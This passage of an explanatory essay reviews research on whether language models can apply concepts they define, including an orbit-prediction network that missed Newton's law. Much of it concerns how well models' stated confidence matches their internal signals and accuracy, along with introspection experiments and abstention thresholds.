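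They begin with why exams work for people. Take a concept such as the haiku, and let X be all the texts that bear on it, including definitions and poems. An interpretation f assigns 1 to the texts it counts as correct and 0 to the rest. There is one right interpretation, f\*, and a set H of interpretations that people actually have. A small set of questions S is a "keystone" if no person with a wrong interpretation can get all of S right:

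if f is in H and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining haikus and when writing them, so one question exposes it. We can infer understanding from a model's correct answer only if models have no misunderstandings that people lack. Mancoridis and colleagues state this condition as M = H, where M and H are the sets of interpretations that models and people can have, though it would be enough for M to be a subset of H.

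To test this, they asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then gave each model three more tasks, using only the concepts it had defined correctly. When the models had to say whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong about 28% of the time, while guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. They failed 40% of the time at producing an example under given constraints, and 40% at editing one so that it did or didn't fit.

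A single correct definition may be too easy a test of understanding, since nobody would say a student understands the quadratic formula before seeing them use it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required a model to classify several examples correctly before they credited it with understanding. Models that met this requirement were only modestly more likely to classify ten further examples correctly.

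The models' ideas about the concepts were inconsistent as well as odd. When researchers asked GPT-4o for an example of a concept and later asked it, in a separate conversation, whether the example fitted, it contradicted itself in about 32% of cases. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so in under 2%. But o3-mini did much worse on a related test, in which models wrote new questions about a subject, answered them and later graded the answers. Its grade differed from the expected one about a third of the time. In one such test, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked its own answer wrong.

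### Objections and newer tests

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people memorise definitions too. Students pass exams by learning standard problems, and many people could define a haiku but not write one. The post also complains that Mancoridis and colleagues doubled their error rates to make chance equal 1, which makes the published numbers look worse. The complaint is fair for the classification rate, published as 0.55, but the post also halves the rates for producing and editing examples, to 20% each. The paper says that it doubled only the classification figures, so those two rates are 40%.

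The lack of a human comparison is the more serious problem. The argument assumes that people who can define a concept correctly can also use it, and Mancoridis and colleagues support this only with examples of mistakes that they think no such person would make. Some of the labels are also debatable. For the psychological biases, they used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts may reasonably disagree about whether a post shows a particular bias. The experiment is good evidence that these models often couldn't use concepts they could define, but weaker evidence that people differ from them as sharply as the theory requires.

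The models are old, and no one seems to have published a rerun on models from 2026. Newer experiments have measured similar gaps in other settings. In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), agents in the video game Minecraft had to work out how something behaved and then use it. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 21 to 26% of attempts. Successive kinds of help raised this to 59 to 64%, and the paper attributes the remaining 36 to 41 points to trouble applying what the agents had been given.

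*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) used a simulated market in which sellers compete by choosing their positions. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried one out in only 1 of 135. GPT-5-mini did better. Under one version of the instructions, it described and carried out correct strategies equally often, in 25.9% of cases, and the paper says this closed the gap. Yet the paper's results still list a gap of 14.8% for that version, presumably because the correct descriptions and the correct actions often came in different cases.

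*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found the largest difference. A Llama model recognised characters' mental states 99.4% of the time when asked about them directly, but answered only 27.5% of questions correctly when it had to apply that knowledge. Help in the prompt and further training each closed part of the gap, so in some of these failures the model had the ability but didn't use it. A user who sees only the wrong answer can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or didn't use it, but may be able to fix the problem with a better prompt.

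### Orbits without gravity

Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate the growth of human understanding with astronomy. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses and could predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force, which also accounts for falling apples and tides. The force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that could do what Kepler did had also learned what Newton knew.

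Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet instead. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points and had it fill in the rest. Its answers were poor, though the task should have been easy for a network that had already been using forces to predict positions.

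Next they trained the network on forces in thousands of solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five didn't contain the distance. As a check, they applied the same procedure to a simple method that was given the planets' true positions, speeds and masses, and got Newton's law every time. The results show that the network's answers didn't follow the inverse-square law, but the five formulas shouldn't be taken for laws that the network had learned, since a search program has to return some formula even when the answers are mostly noise.

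Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the test with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given for ten of them, and had to supply the force for the rest. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most results were poor. These models can recite Newton's law of gravitation, and the masses within one solar system don't change, so a model that used the law would have needed only one of the ten numbers to work out the rest. Because the prompt didn't say that gravity was relevant, the test shows that the models failed to recognise where the law applied, but it doesn't show that they were unable to apply it.

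The same method gives weaker evidence that networks trained on Othello rely on an internal board than the experiments that edited those boards. Vafa and colleagues assigned each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network on 100 examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network already trained on Othello scored 0.70, no better than an untrained one at 0.71. It had apparently learned just enough of the board to find legal moves. But when the researchers trained both networks to identify which colour had more discs, the one already trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%, so what it had learned about the board helped with some new tasks and not others.

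In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit network's failure partly to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring points were no more alike than those for distant ones. The trained network still represented space imprecisely, and it couldn't compute gravity without accurate distances. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

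That gave better predictions but not yet Newton. When the network could see the last 100 positions, a probe could read the shape of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, and the force less well. When it could see only the last two, the reverse was true. Two positions are enough to predict the next one, but only with the help of the acceleration a, which comes from the force:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a × (time step)²

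Given 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. This Keplerian method was more accurate over long stretches because noise affects it less, so training for the best predictions favoured it even though it contains less physics.

Liu and colleagues showed that the failure wasn't inherent in this kind of network. They didn't show that their Newtonian network would pass the original test, because they looked for forces with probes and didn't retrain it on a new task. The equation above also makes the force fairly easy to recover from any accurate prediction based on two positions. One way to tell the two networks apart would be to ask where the planet would go if the Sun suddenly lost half its mass, because an ellipse fitted to the old path gives the wrong answer.

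### What the results of late 2026 change

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, requires a solver to discover the rules of small game-like environments. When the foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize's results as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

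Models have also solved famous problems in mathematics. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 question about how sharply waves can focus. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science. A Claude model had found the core of the algorithm without human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

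These proofs are better evidence of ability than most test scores. Nobody had written them down before, so the models can't have memorised them. A cue like BERT's "not" couldn't have produced them either, because a proof is correct only if every step follows, and a computer checked each step of the smoothing proof.

Several sceptical claims from 2022 have therefore failed. Mitchell and Krakauer quote an essay by Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun that called language models "doomed to a shallow understanding". That is no longer credible if shallow understanding is supposed to limit what a system can do. Mitchell and Krakauer wrote that AI systems could not form abstractions, reason about what might have been or test hypotheses by acting. ARC-AGI-3 requires at least the first and last of these. The results also undermine their expectation that people would keep the advantage where knowledge is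 limited, since the test's environments are new to everyone. Browning and LeCun also made a stricter prediction, that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. These results don't test it, because leading models now learn from images and rewards too.

Other sceptical points still hold. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, are a poor measure of competence that carries over to other tasks. Astra's score, for example, differed by 30 points between two setups of the same test, so a user can't predict from either score how well it will discover the rules of another system, such as unfamiliar software. The paper also claims that models lack robust competence in many reasoning tasks, but this has held up poorly for mathematics.

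A correct answer can also rest on something other than the intended idea. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave models 480 simple puzzles in the style of the first ARC test and asked for the rule behind each answer. When the coloured grids were written out as numbers, o3 solved 77.1%, while people, who saw pictures, solved 73%. But the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. In one puzzle the idea was to remove the top and bottom objects, but Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the objects by size and then by the number that stood for their colour. People couldn't use those numbers because they didn't see them, which may explain some of the difference between their rules and the models'.

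When the models received pictures too, o3's score fell to 5.6%, or 29.2% if it could write and run programs, though many of its rules were still right. In this case the score understated the models' abilities, because they often found the rule but couldn't produce the grid. Beger and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer ones may well do better on both counts. The results of late 2026 show how much some abilities have improved, but they don't show that the others have improved as much.

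### How little a good summary tells

Suppose a coding agent is told to read a program until it fully understands how logins work. It writes an accurate summary and starts changing the code. If a human colleague had written the summary, it would be decent evidence that they could predict what happens when a user changes their password while logged in on another device. How strong the evidence is for a model depends on how often models write good summaries but can't make such predictions.

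The Potemkin experiment allows a rough estimate for definitions. Let D mean that a model defines a concept correctly and A that it then applies the concept correctly. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | D) = P(D | A) × P(A) / P(D)

P(D | A) can't be more than 1, and P(D) was 0.942, so a correct definition could multiply the probability of correct application by at most 1/0.942, or about 1.06. Someone who began by thinking that a model had a 60% chance of applying a concept correctly should have raised that to 64% at most. This would hold even if the models' abilities were closely linked, because a test that nearly everyone passes provides little information about those who pass it. A wrong definition, being rare, could provide much more.

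Summaries are probably similar, since current models write good ones of most texts. A good summary is therefore hardly a reason to stop reading, though a bad one is a reason to continue. The agent's summary would be more informative if it came with a correct prediction about the changed password, because making that prediction is closer to what the job requires. Similarly, a model may correctly restate a request for an exercise plan that is easy on the knees and still include jumping squats in week three.

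## Whether stated confidence reports an internal state

A user can ask a model how sure it is instead of judging its summary. Suppose a model asked for the name of a hare's nest correctly answers "form" and says it is 95% confident. On one view, the model has learned how people talk about confidence, and it gives a high number because people who give short, definite answers usually sound sure of them. A model told to continue until it is 95% confident would then stop when the conversation sounds finished. On the other view, the model has made some assessment of its answer and is reporting it, so the same instruction could make it stop when it is likely to succeed.

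*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) gave the second view early support by finding that models' answer probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. But people who use the popular prompts rely on stated confidence, which often differs from answer probability. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two in 30 models and found only a weak link on average, though the link was stronger for easier questions. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no correlation between stated confidence and the other signals it measured, including probes on the activations (0.086, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

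### Confidence as learned talk

If models had merely picked up how people talk about being sure, we would expect their stated confidence to be only weakly linked to answer probability. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, studied models whose training texts are public to find where their statements of confidence come from. After a model had answered a question, they asked it for the probability that its answer was correct. They then retrieved ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a probability. For each text, they estimated whether training on it would push the model in the same direction as training on the confidence statement.

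In OLMo2-13B, texts about the subject won 0.78 comparisons for every one they lost to texts about confidence. A text that merely contained the word "confidence" could therefore influence the stated confidence more than a text about hares. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, however, texts about the subject won 1.42 comparisons for every loss. The method finds texts by the words they share with the question, so it misses relevant texts that are worded differently.

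Even a consistent result wouldn't settle whether stated confidence reports an internal state. A child learns what "90% sure" means from conversations that have nothing to do with hares, and can later use the phrase to express a real doubt about hares. Knowing where a model learned the words isn't enough to know what determines the number it gives in a particular case. To find that out, researchers have to look at what happens inside the model between the answer and the rating.

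### Assessed while answering

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues did this at Google DeepMind in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), mainly with the company's open model Gemma 3 27B. The model first answered thousands of trivia questions. The researchers then showed it each question again with its answer and told it to pick one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any written reasoning.

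They compared two hypotheses. On the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes a confidence rating from the question and answer only when someone asks for one. On the cached retrieval hypothesis, it assesses the answer while processing it, stores the result, and retrieves it when a rating is needed.

The order of the text lets us tell these apart. A model's activations at any token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In this prompt, the answer came first, then a line break, then the request for a rating. If the activations at the line break already hold a confidence rating, the model can't have produced it in response to the request.

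In the first experiment, which used steering, Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the model's average activations for 25 answers it had rated "No chance" from the average for 25 it had rated "Almost certain". All 50 answers were correct, so the resulting direction wouldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding this direction at the line break raised the model's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the final colon, where the model is about to give its rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token immediately after the line break had no effect. This suggests that the model forms an assessment at the line break and moves it to the colon later.

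The researchers next used patching, which tests whether restoring one position is enough to bring a behaviour back. They took answers that the model had rated highly and replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, which removed the information about what the answer was. The model's ratings fell to the lowest label. They then restored the original activations at one position at a time. Restoring the line break at layer 25 brought back 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token brought back none. The line break therefore matters, but most of the information must also reach the rating by other routes.

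The activations at the line break might still have encoded the answer, such as "form", and not an assessment of it. To rule this out, the researchers swapped these activations between questions. When they inserted the activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, the rating fell, although the text of the question and answer hadn't changed. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar ratings didn't produce these shifts, so the activations must have carried information about confidence that could transfer to a different question.

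Finally, the researchers blocked the colon's access to particular earlier tokens. Blocking its access to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking its access to an irrelevant token. Blocking its access to the line break changed about 21% with a short prompt but made no difference with the original long prompt, probably because the information could pass through the many tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues think these results rule out just-in-time computation. The steering and swap experiments are better evidence, because information blocked on one route can still reach the colon by another.

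### What the assessment contains

The model's stated confidence seems to depend on an evaluation of the finished answer and not on how easily the model produced it. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the stored assessment was just a copy of the answer's token probabilities by summarising those probabilities in six ways, including their average, their lowest value and the probability of the first token. Together the summaries explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Interventions just before the answer began, where the model chooses its first word, had no effect on stated confidence.

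The evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues call sophisticated wasn't especially accurate. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token probability. The extra 38% helps predict what confidence the model will state, and some of it may be bias. The experiments are strong evidence that the stated number has an internal cause beyond the words of the request, but much weaker evidence that it is a good guide to whether the answer is right.

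The researchers found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers. They didn't test whether telling a model to sound cautious changes the stored assessment or only the number it states. The answer would matter for a prompt that mentions 95%.

### A probe that outperforms the report

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied how well a model's stated confidence matches what it can do. They tested three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three prompts. The first was to solve a problem, with no mention of confidence. The second was to rate the chance of solving the problem, without solving it. The third was to give a rating first and then solve the problem.

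Researchers ran each problem 50 times to measure how often the model solved it. They then trained a probe to predict that success rate from the activations at the end of the first prompt, before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured success rates, so the activations contained good information about which problems the model would solve. The model's stated confidence ratings were far less accurate, with an average calibration gap of 36 points.

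A second probe predicted the stated rating. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the activations, and Miao and Ungar measured the angle between the two. If u and v are their lists of weights, the cosine of the angle is

cos θ = (u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| × |v|)

where |u| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists. It is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In Qwen it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model keeps "how likely am I to be correct" apart from "how confident do I say I am".

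The angle is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because two quantities can rise and fall together even if a model stores them in different places. Suppose a shop's file on each customer lists height first and shoe size second. A probe for height uses only the first number and a probe for shoe size only the second, so their directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular, even though tall people mostly have large feet. Also, almost any two randomly chosen directions are close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, such as Qwen's activations. The 36-point gap shows more directly that the model's stated confidence departs from its accuracy.

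Miao and Ungar's most striking result came from the third prompt, which asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one pass. Here they compared directions of another kind, the difference between average activations for high and low confidence and the same difference for high and low accuracy. When the model only gave a rating, the cosine between these directions reached +0.26, a modest agreement. Under the third prompt it fell as low as −0.63, so high confidence pointed towards the activations typical of problems the model gets wrong. The two figures come from different layers (21 and 15), which somewhat exaggerates the drop, but the cosine was negative throughout the network under the third prompt.

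They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the effort of solving a problem gets mistaken for confidence. That explanation fits the experiment badly. The combined prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, so the model hadn't yet written any reasoning. The instruction to do both tasks was apparently enough to disturb the rating.

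Miao and Ungar then steered the model's confidence ratings in a separate pass in which it only gave ratings, using the accuracy probe to decide how far to push each rating up or down. The average calibration gap fell from 36.0 points to 10.7 in Qwen, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 14.9 to 3.7 in Llama. The researchers averaged 50 ratings per question, which people don't do in ordinary conversation.

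### Whether the findings conflict

Kumaran and colleagues traced confidence ratings back to what they describe as a real self-assessment, while Miao and Ungar compared ratings with accuracy and describe the two as detached. Both can be right, because a rating may faithfully report a self-assessment that is itself a poor guide to accuracy.

The experiments also differ in ways that could change the result. Gemma 3 27B is several times larger than Miao and Ungar's models and was trained to follow instructions, whereas the main measurements on Qwen used a version that had only been pretrained. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since judging whether "form" is the right word for a hare's nest is easier than predicting whether one will solve a page of algebra.

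The two experiments differ most in when the model had to state its confidence. Gemma rated an answer it could see, while Qwen had to predict its success before producing one. A prompt that tells a model to ask questions until it is 95% sure it can complete the task also requires a prediction, because the model has to judge its confidence before writing the workout plan. Miao and Ungar's results, which are less encouraging, are therefore closer to the popular prompts. But neither experiment included requests with missing information, so neither measured whether confidence drops when the user leaves out something relevant, such as a bad knee.

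Both sets of results are consistent with a model containing a useful signal about its own accuracy that its stated confidence reflects poorly, though how poorly varies a good deal. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small relative of Kumaran and colleagues' model, on similar trivia questions. The model gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, and its ratings had an AUROC of only 0.554. Probes on the same model scored between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on where in the network they read.

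*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison for models that read news articles and forecast events. It used two general models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, and Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which had extra training in forecasting.

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | Calibration gap, stated | Calibration gap, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
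| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.67 | 0.77 | 28.7 points | 5.4 points |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.69 | 0.78 | 25.5 points | 10.2 points |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 9.3 points | 4.4 points |

The forecaster's stated confidence ranked its answers as well as the probe did, and only the scale was wrong. When it stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time. A scale error is easier to work around, because a user who knows about it can choose a different threshold. The two general models' stated confidence also seems to have ranked answers less accurately than the probe did. For GLM-4.7-Flash, however, the probe's advantage in ranking was no longer statistically clear after Sarfati and colleagues removed cases in which the reasoning had revealed the answer.

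A probe can find information that the network never uses, so a probe that detects mistakes doesn't show that the models "know" when they are wrong and don't admit it. The probe learns from thousands of graded answers which patterns in the activations go with mistakes, and training may never have required the model to learn this.

### Why the numbers are so high

When models misstate their confidence, they usually state it too high. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that got 16 to 29% of a hard ten-choice test right stated an average confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Newer models are also overconfident. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B answered mathematics problems ten times each. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated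 a confidence below 50%, and the ratings clustered at a few high values whether the answers were right or wrong. These are all small open models, and the leading commercial ones may behave differently.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the cause to a small portion of the network. The researchers took questions that two 3-billion-parameter models had answered wrongly but confidently, and replaced the wrong answer with the right one before asking for a confidence rating. They concentrated on cases where the swap made a high rating much less likely, meaning that the model had given higher confidence to its own wrong answer than to the right one. They then traced which connections in the network accounted for the difference.

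In Qwen2.5-3B, keeping only 3,000 of about 528,000 connections reproduced most of the inflated confidence. Removing those connections eliminated 75 to 79% of the model's preference for high numbers, and the figure for Llama-3.2-3B was about 74%. Most of the parts that mattered were in the middle and later layers, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions. Damping them in Qwen cut the calibration gap on one set from 49 points to 11. Lowering every stated confidence would also narrow this gap, so the improvement doesn't show that the model got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

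The obvious remedy is to reward honest ratings during training. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, gave a model that stated confidence p a reward of 2p − p² if its answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

which is highest when p equals q. So a model that is right 60% of the time in some kind of case does best by stating 60%. After this training, the calibration gap fell from 38.3 points to 4.9 and accuracy rose slightly. Guo and colleagues found that the training had changed the model's internal representations very little. They infer that it sharpened a signal the model already had, which fits the evidence from probes.

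Rewards work only on numbers that a model actually tries. If it states the value i with probability πᵢ, training changes its tendency to do so in proportion to

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

where uᵢ is the average reward for that value and J the average reward overall. A model that states 30% once in a thousand answers hardly learns when 30% would have been right. Wang and colleagues observed this in Qwen3-8B. Training with a similar reward narrowed the calibration gap but didn't improve discrimination. On a harder set of problems, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower and its average confidence only 9.7% lower. They got better results by first showing the model examples with ratings from across the whole scale.

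Cacioli ran into the same problem by accident. He had Gemma 3 4B answer each training question ten times, and used the number of correct answers to set the confidence it should learn to state. His planned experiment left out questions the model usually got wrong, so nearly all the examples taught it to state 95%, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. When he put the hard questions back, it rose to 0.774. The model then stated only two confidence levels. It was right 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%, and 22.3% of the time when it stated 5%. This second experiment wasn't part of his registered plan, and the model's accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to state its confidence more informatively if its training includes enough questions it usually gets wrong.

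### Confidence in models that reason first

Sarfati and colleagues found little sign that writing out its reasoning leads a forecasting model to notice problems and lower its confidence. They made a 32-billion-parameter model skip its reasoning and answer immediately. On 67% of questions in the main test, it gave the answer it most often reached after reasoning, and its stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning (a correlation of 0.90). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and led the model to settle on the same wrong answer in 72%.

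A probe at the end of the prompt could also predict whether the 8-billion-parameter forecaster's answer would be right, with an AUROC of about 0.76, before the model had done any reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues also used the spread of a model's possible answers at that point. When one answer clearly dominated, they let the model skip the reasoning, which cut the text it generated by 30 to 47% with no loss of accuracy.

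This may be peculiar to forecasting from news articles. The smaller forecaster was right on 86 to 94% of questions when an article in the prompt mentioned the correct answer, and on about 30% otherwise, so much of its work was finding an answer already in the prompt. Mathematics requires more intermediate steps. Sarfati and colleagues tested a probe on competition problems, placing it just before the final answer, and it separated Qwen3-8B's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for token probabilities. This is good evidence of a signal of correctness once the model has worked through the problem, but not that the model had the answer from the start.

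Other experiments suggest that the rating often doesn't depend on the reasoning before it. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) hid increasing amounts of the reasoning from models that work with images and text. Stated confidence fell slightly as the hidden share rose to 75%, then rose again when all of it was hidden. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe could detect that a model was reasoning from corrupted input, but the model's stated confidence reflected only whether the result looked plausible. By contrast, Kumaran and colleagues found that when Magistral Small answered trivia questions, information about its eventual rating built up during the reasoning and peaked at the end.

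The written reasoning can also leave out what changed the forecast. When Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article from the prompt, the stated probability changed by more than five points in 460 cases. In 107 of these cases, the reasoning text changed no more than it would have by chance. The probe's output still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107 cases.

It isn't obvious which internal quantity a faithful report should match. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared how decisive a model's wording was with three estimates of its internal confidence. The first used hidden activations together with token probabilities, the second used token probabilities alone, and the third measured how often the model repeated a step when it tried again. On a set of very hard expert questions, the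 reasoning model QwQ-32B was right 11.2% of the time. The three estimates of its confidence were 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70, while its wording scored 0.55 for decisiveness. The wording greatly understated the model's confidence by the first estimate but was fairly faithful by the second.

All three estimates were far above the model's accuracy. The comparison is rough because the estimates are averages over steps of reasoning, and a wrong answer can contain many correct steps. But it shows that even a perfectly faithful report of an internal state could mislead a user if the model's activations and repeated attempts all favour a wrong answer.

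### Experiments on introspection

A person can usually tell that they are hungry without watching themselves walk to the fridge. Philosophers call this privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain what a model would need in order to introspect. A language model can sometimes name its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. But a high temperature produces odd sentences, and anyone who reads them can make the same guess, so the model's correct answer doesn't show that it introspected.

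Van Duijn and colleagues describe the evidence for privileged access as mixed. In one study, a model trained to predict its own behaviour appeared to use information that its behaviour alone didn't reveal. In another, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and each model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

The best-known positive result came from Jack Lindsey at Anthropic in 2025. Lindsey added the direction for a concept to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. They detected the change far more often than expected if they had no access to it. Someone reading only the prompt couldn't have detected it, because the text was the same either way.

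In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel question what the models in Lindsey's experiment had detected. In that experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four open models frequently reported an alteration in these trials too, even when the instructions told them to distinguish the two cases. They seem to have noticed that something was odd without being able to tell where it came from. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly argues that models can detect an injected concept without identifying it. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models, because people outside Anthropic have no access to their activations, so those models might have passed.

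They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well as the models. When the researchers scrambled the labels so that they could no longer be predicted from the text, Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

However, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models predict their own behaviour in ways that other models can't match, and that they acquire this ability without special training. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) shows that researchers can train a model to report simple internal signals, but leaves open whether models have privileged access without such training. Introspection in models is probably several abilities, so a model may be able to predict its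 own choices but fail to notice that someone has changed its activations.

Singh and colleagues call something introspection only if the model has privileged access to its own states and also represents them as states, as when a person thinks "I was only guessing". They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some measure of the activations passed a fixed level, and that it would often be right without any self-monitoring in their sense. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the assessment at the line break is anything more than such a rule.

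A model doesn't need the stronger kind to stop asking questions at the right time, as long as some internal signal reliably drops when the user hasn't mentioned an injury and the drop makes the model ask.

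## Whether a threshold in the prompt controls behaviour

The experiments on stated confidence traced where a model's ratings come from but left open whether confidence affects what the model does next. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by letting models decline to answer questions. The team overlaps with the Google DeepMind team that found Gemma's assessment at the line break. They used GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, which are all older than today's leading models and are not reasoning models.

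### When models may abstain

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and another model supplied three wrong options for each. One question asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The options were Linus Pauling, Michio Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate". Each model went through the same 1,000 questions several times under different instructions.

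In the first phase, the model had to pick one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability it assigned to its answer and used 1,000 other questions to rescale that probability to match the share of right answers more closely. In a separate pass, they asked the model to state its confidence. Nothing in this phase mentioned abstaining, so these measurements couldn't simply reflect a decision to abstain. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right.

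The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no right answer among the options (they all had one) and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its rescaled answer probability from the first phase, which I'll call its confidence, predicted which questions it would skip. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easy it was to find relevant text on Wikipedia.

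Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve to these decisions and estimated that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, which they call its implicit threshold. The threshold was 74% for DeepSeek, 67.5% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma. GPT-4o's figure seems to depend on the details of the fit, because the paper's coefficients for a simpler curve, based on confidence alone, put it at about 56%. Around the threshold, ten more points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by only about 12 points, so GPT-4o still answered many questions on which it had little confidence.

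### Steering a model towards caution

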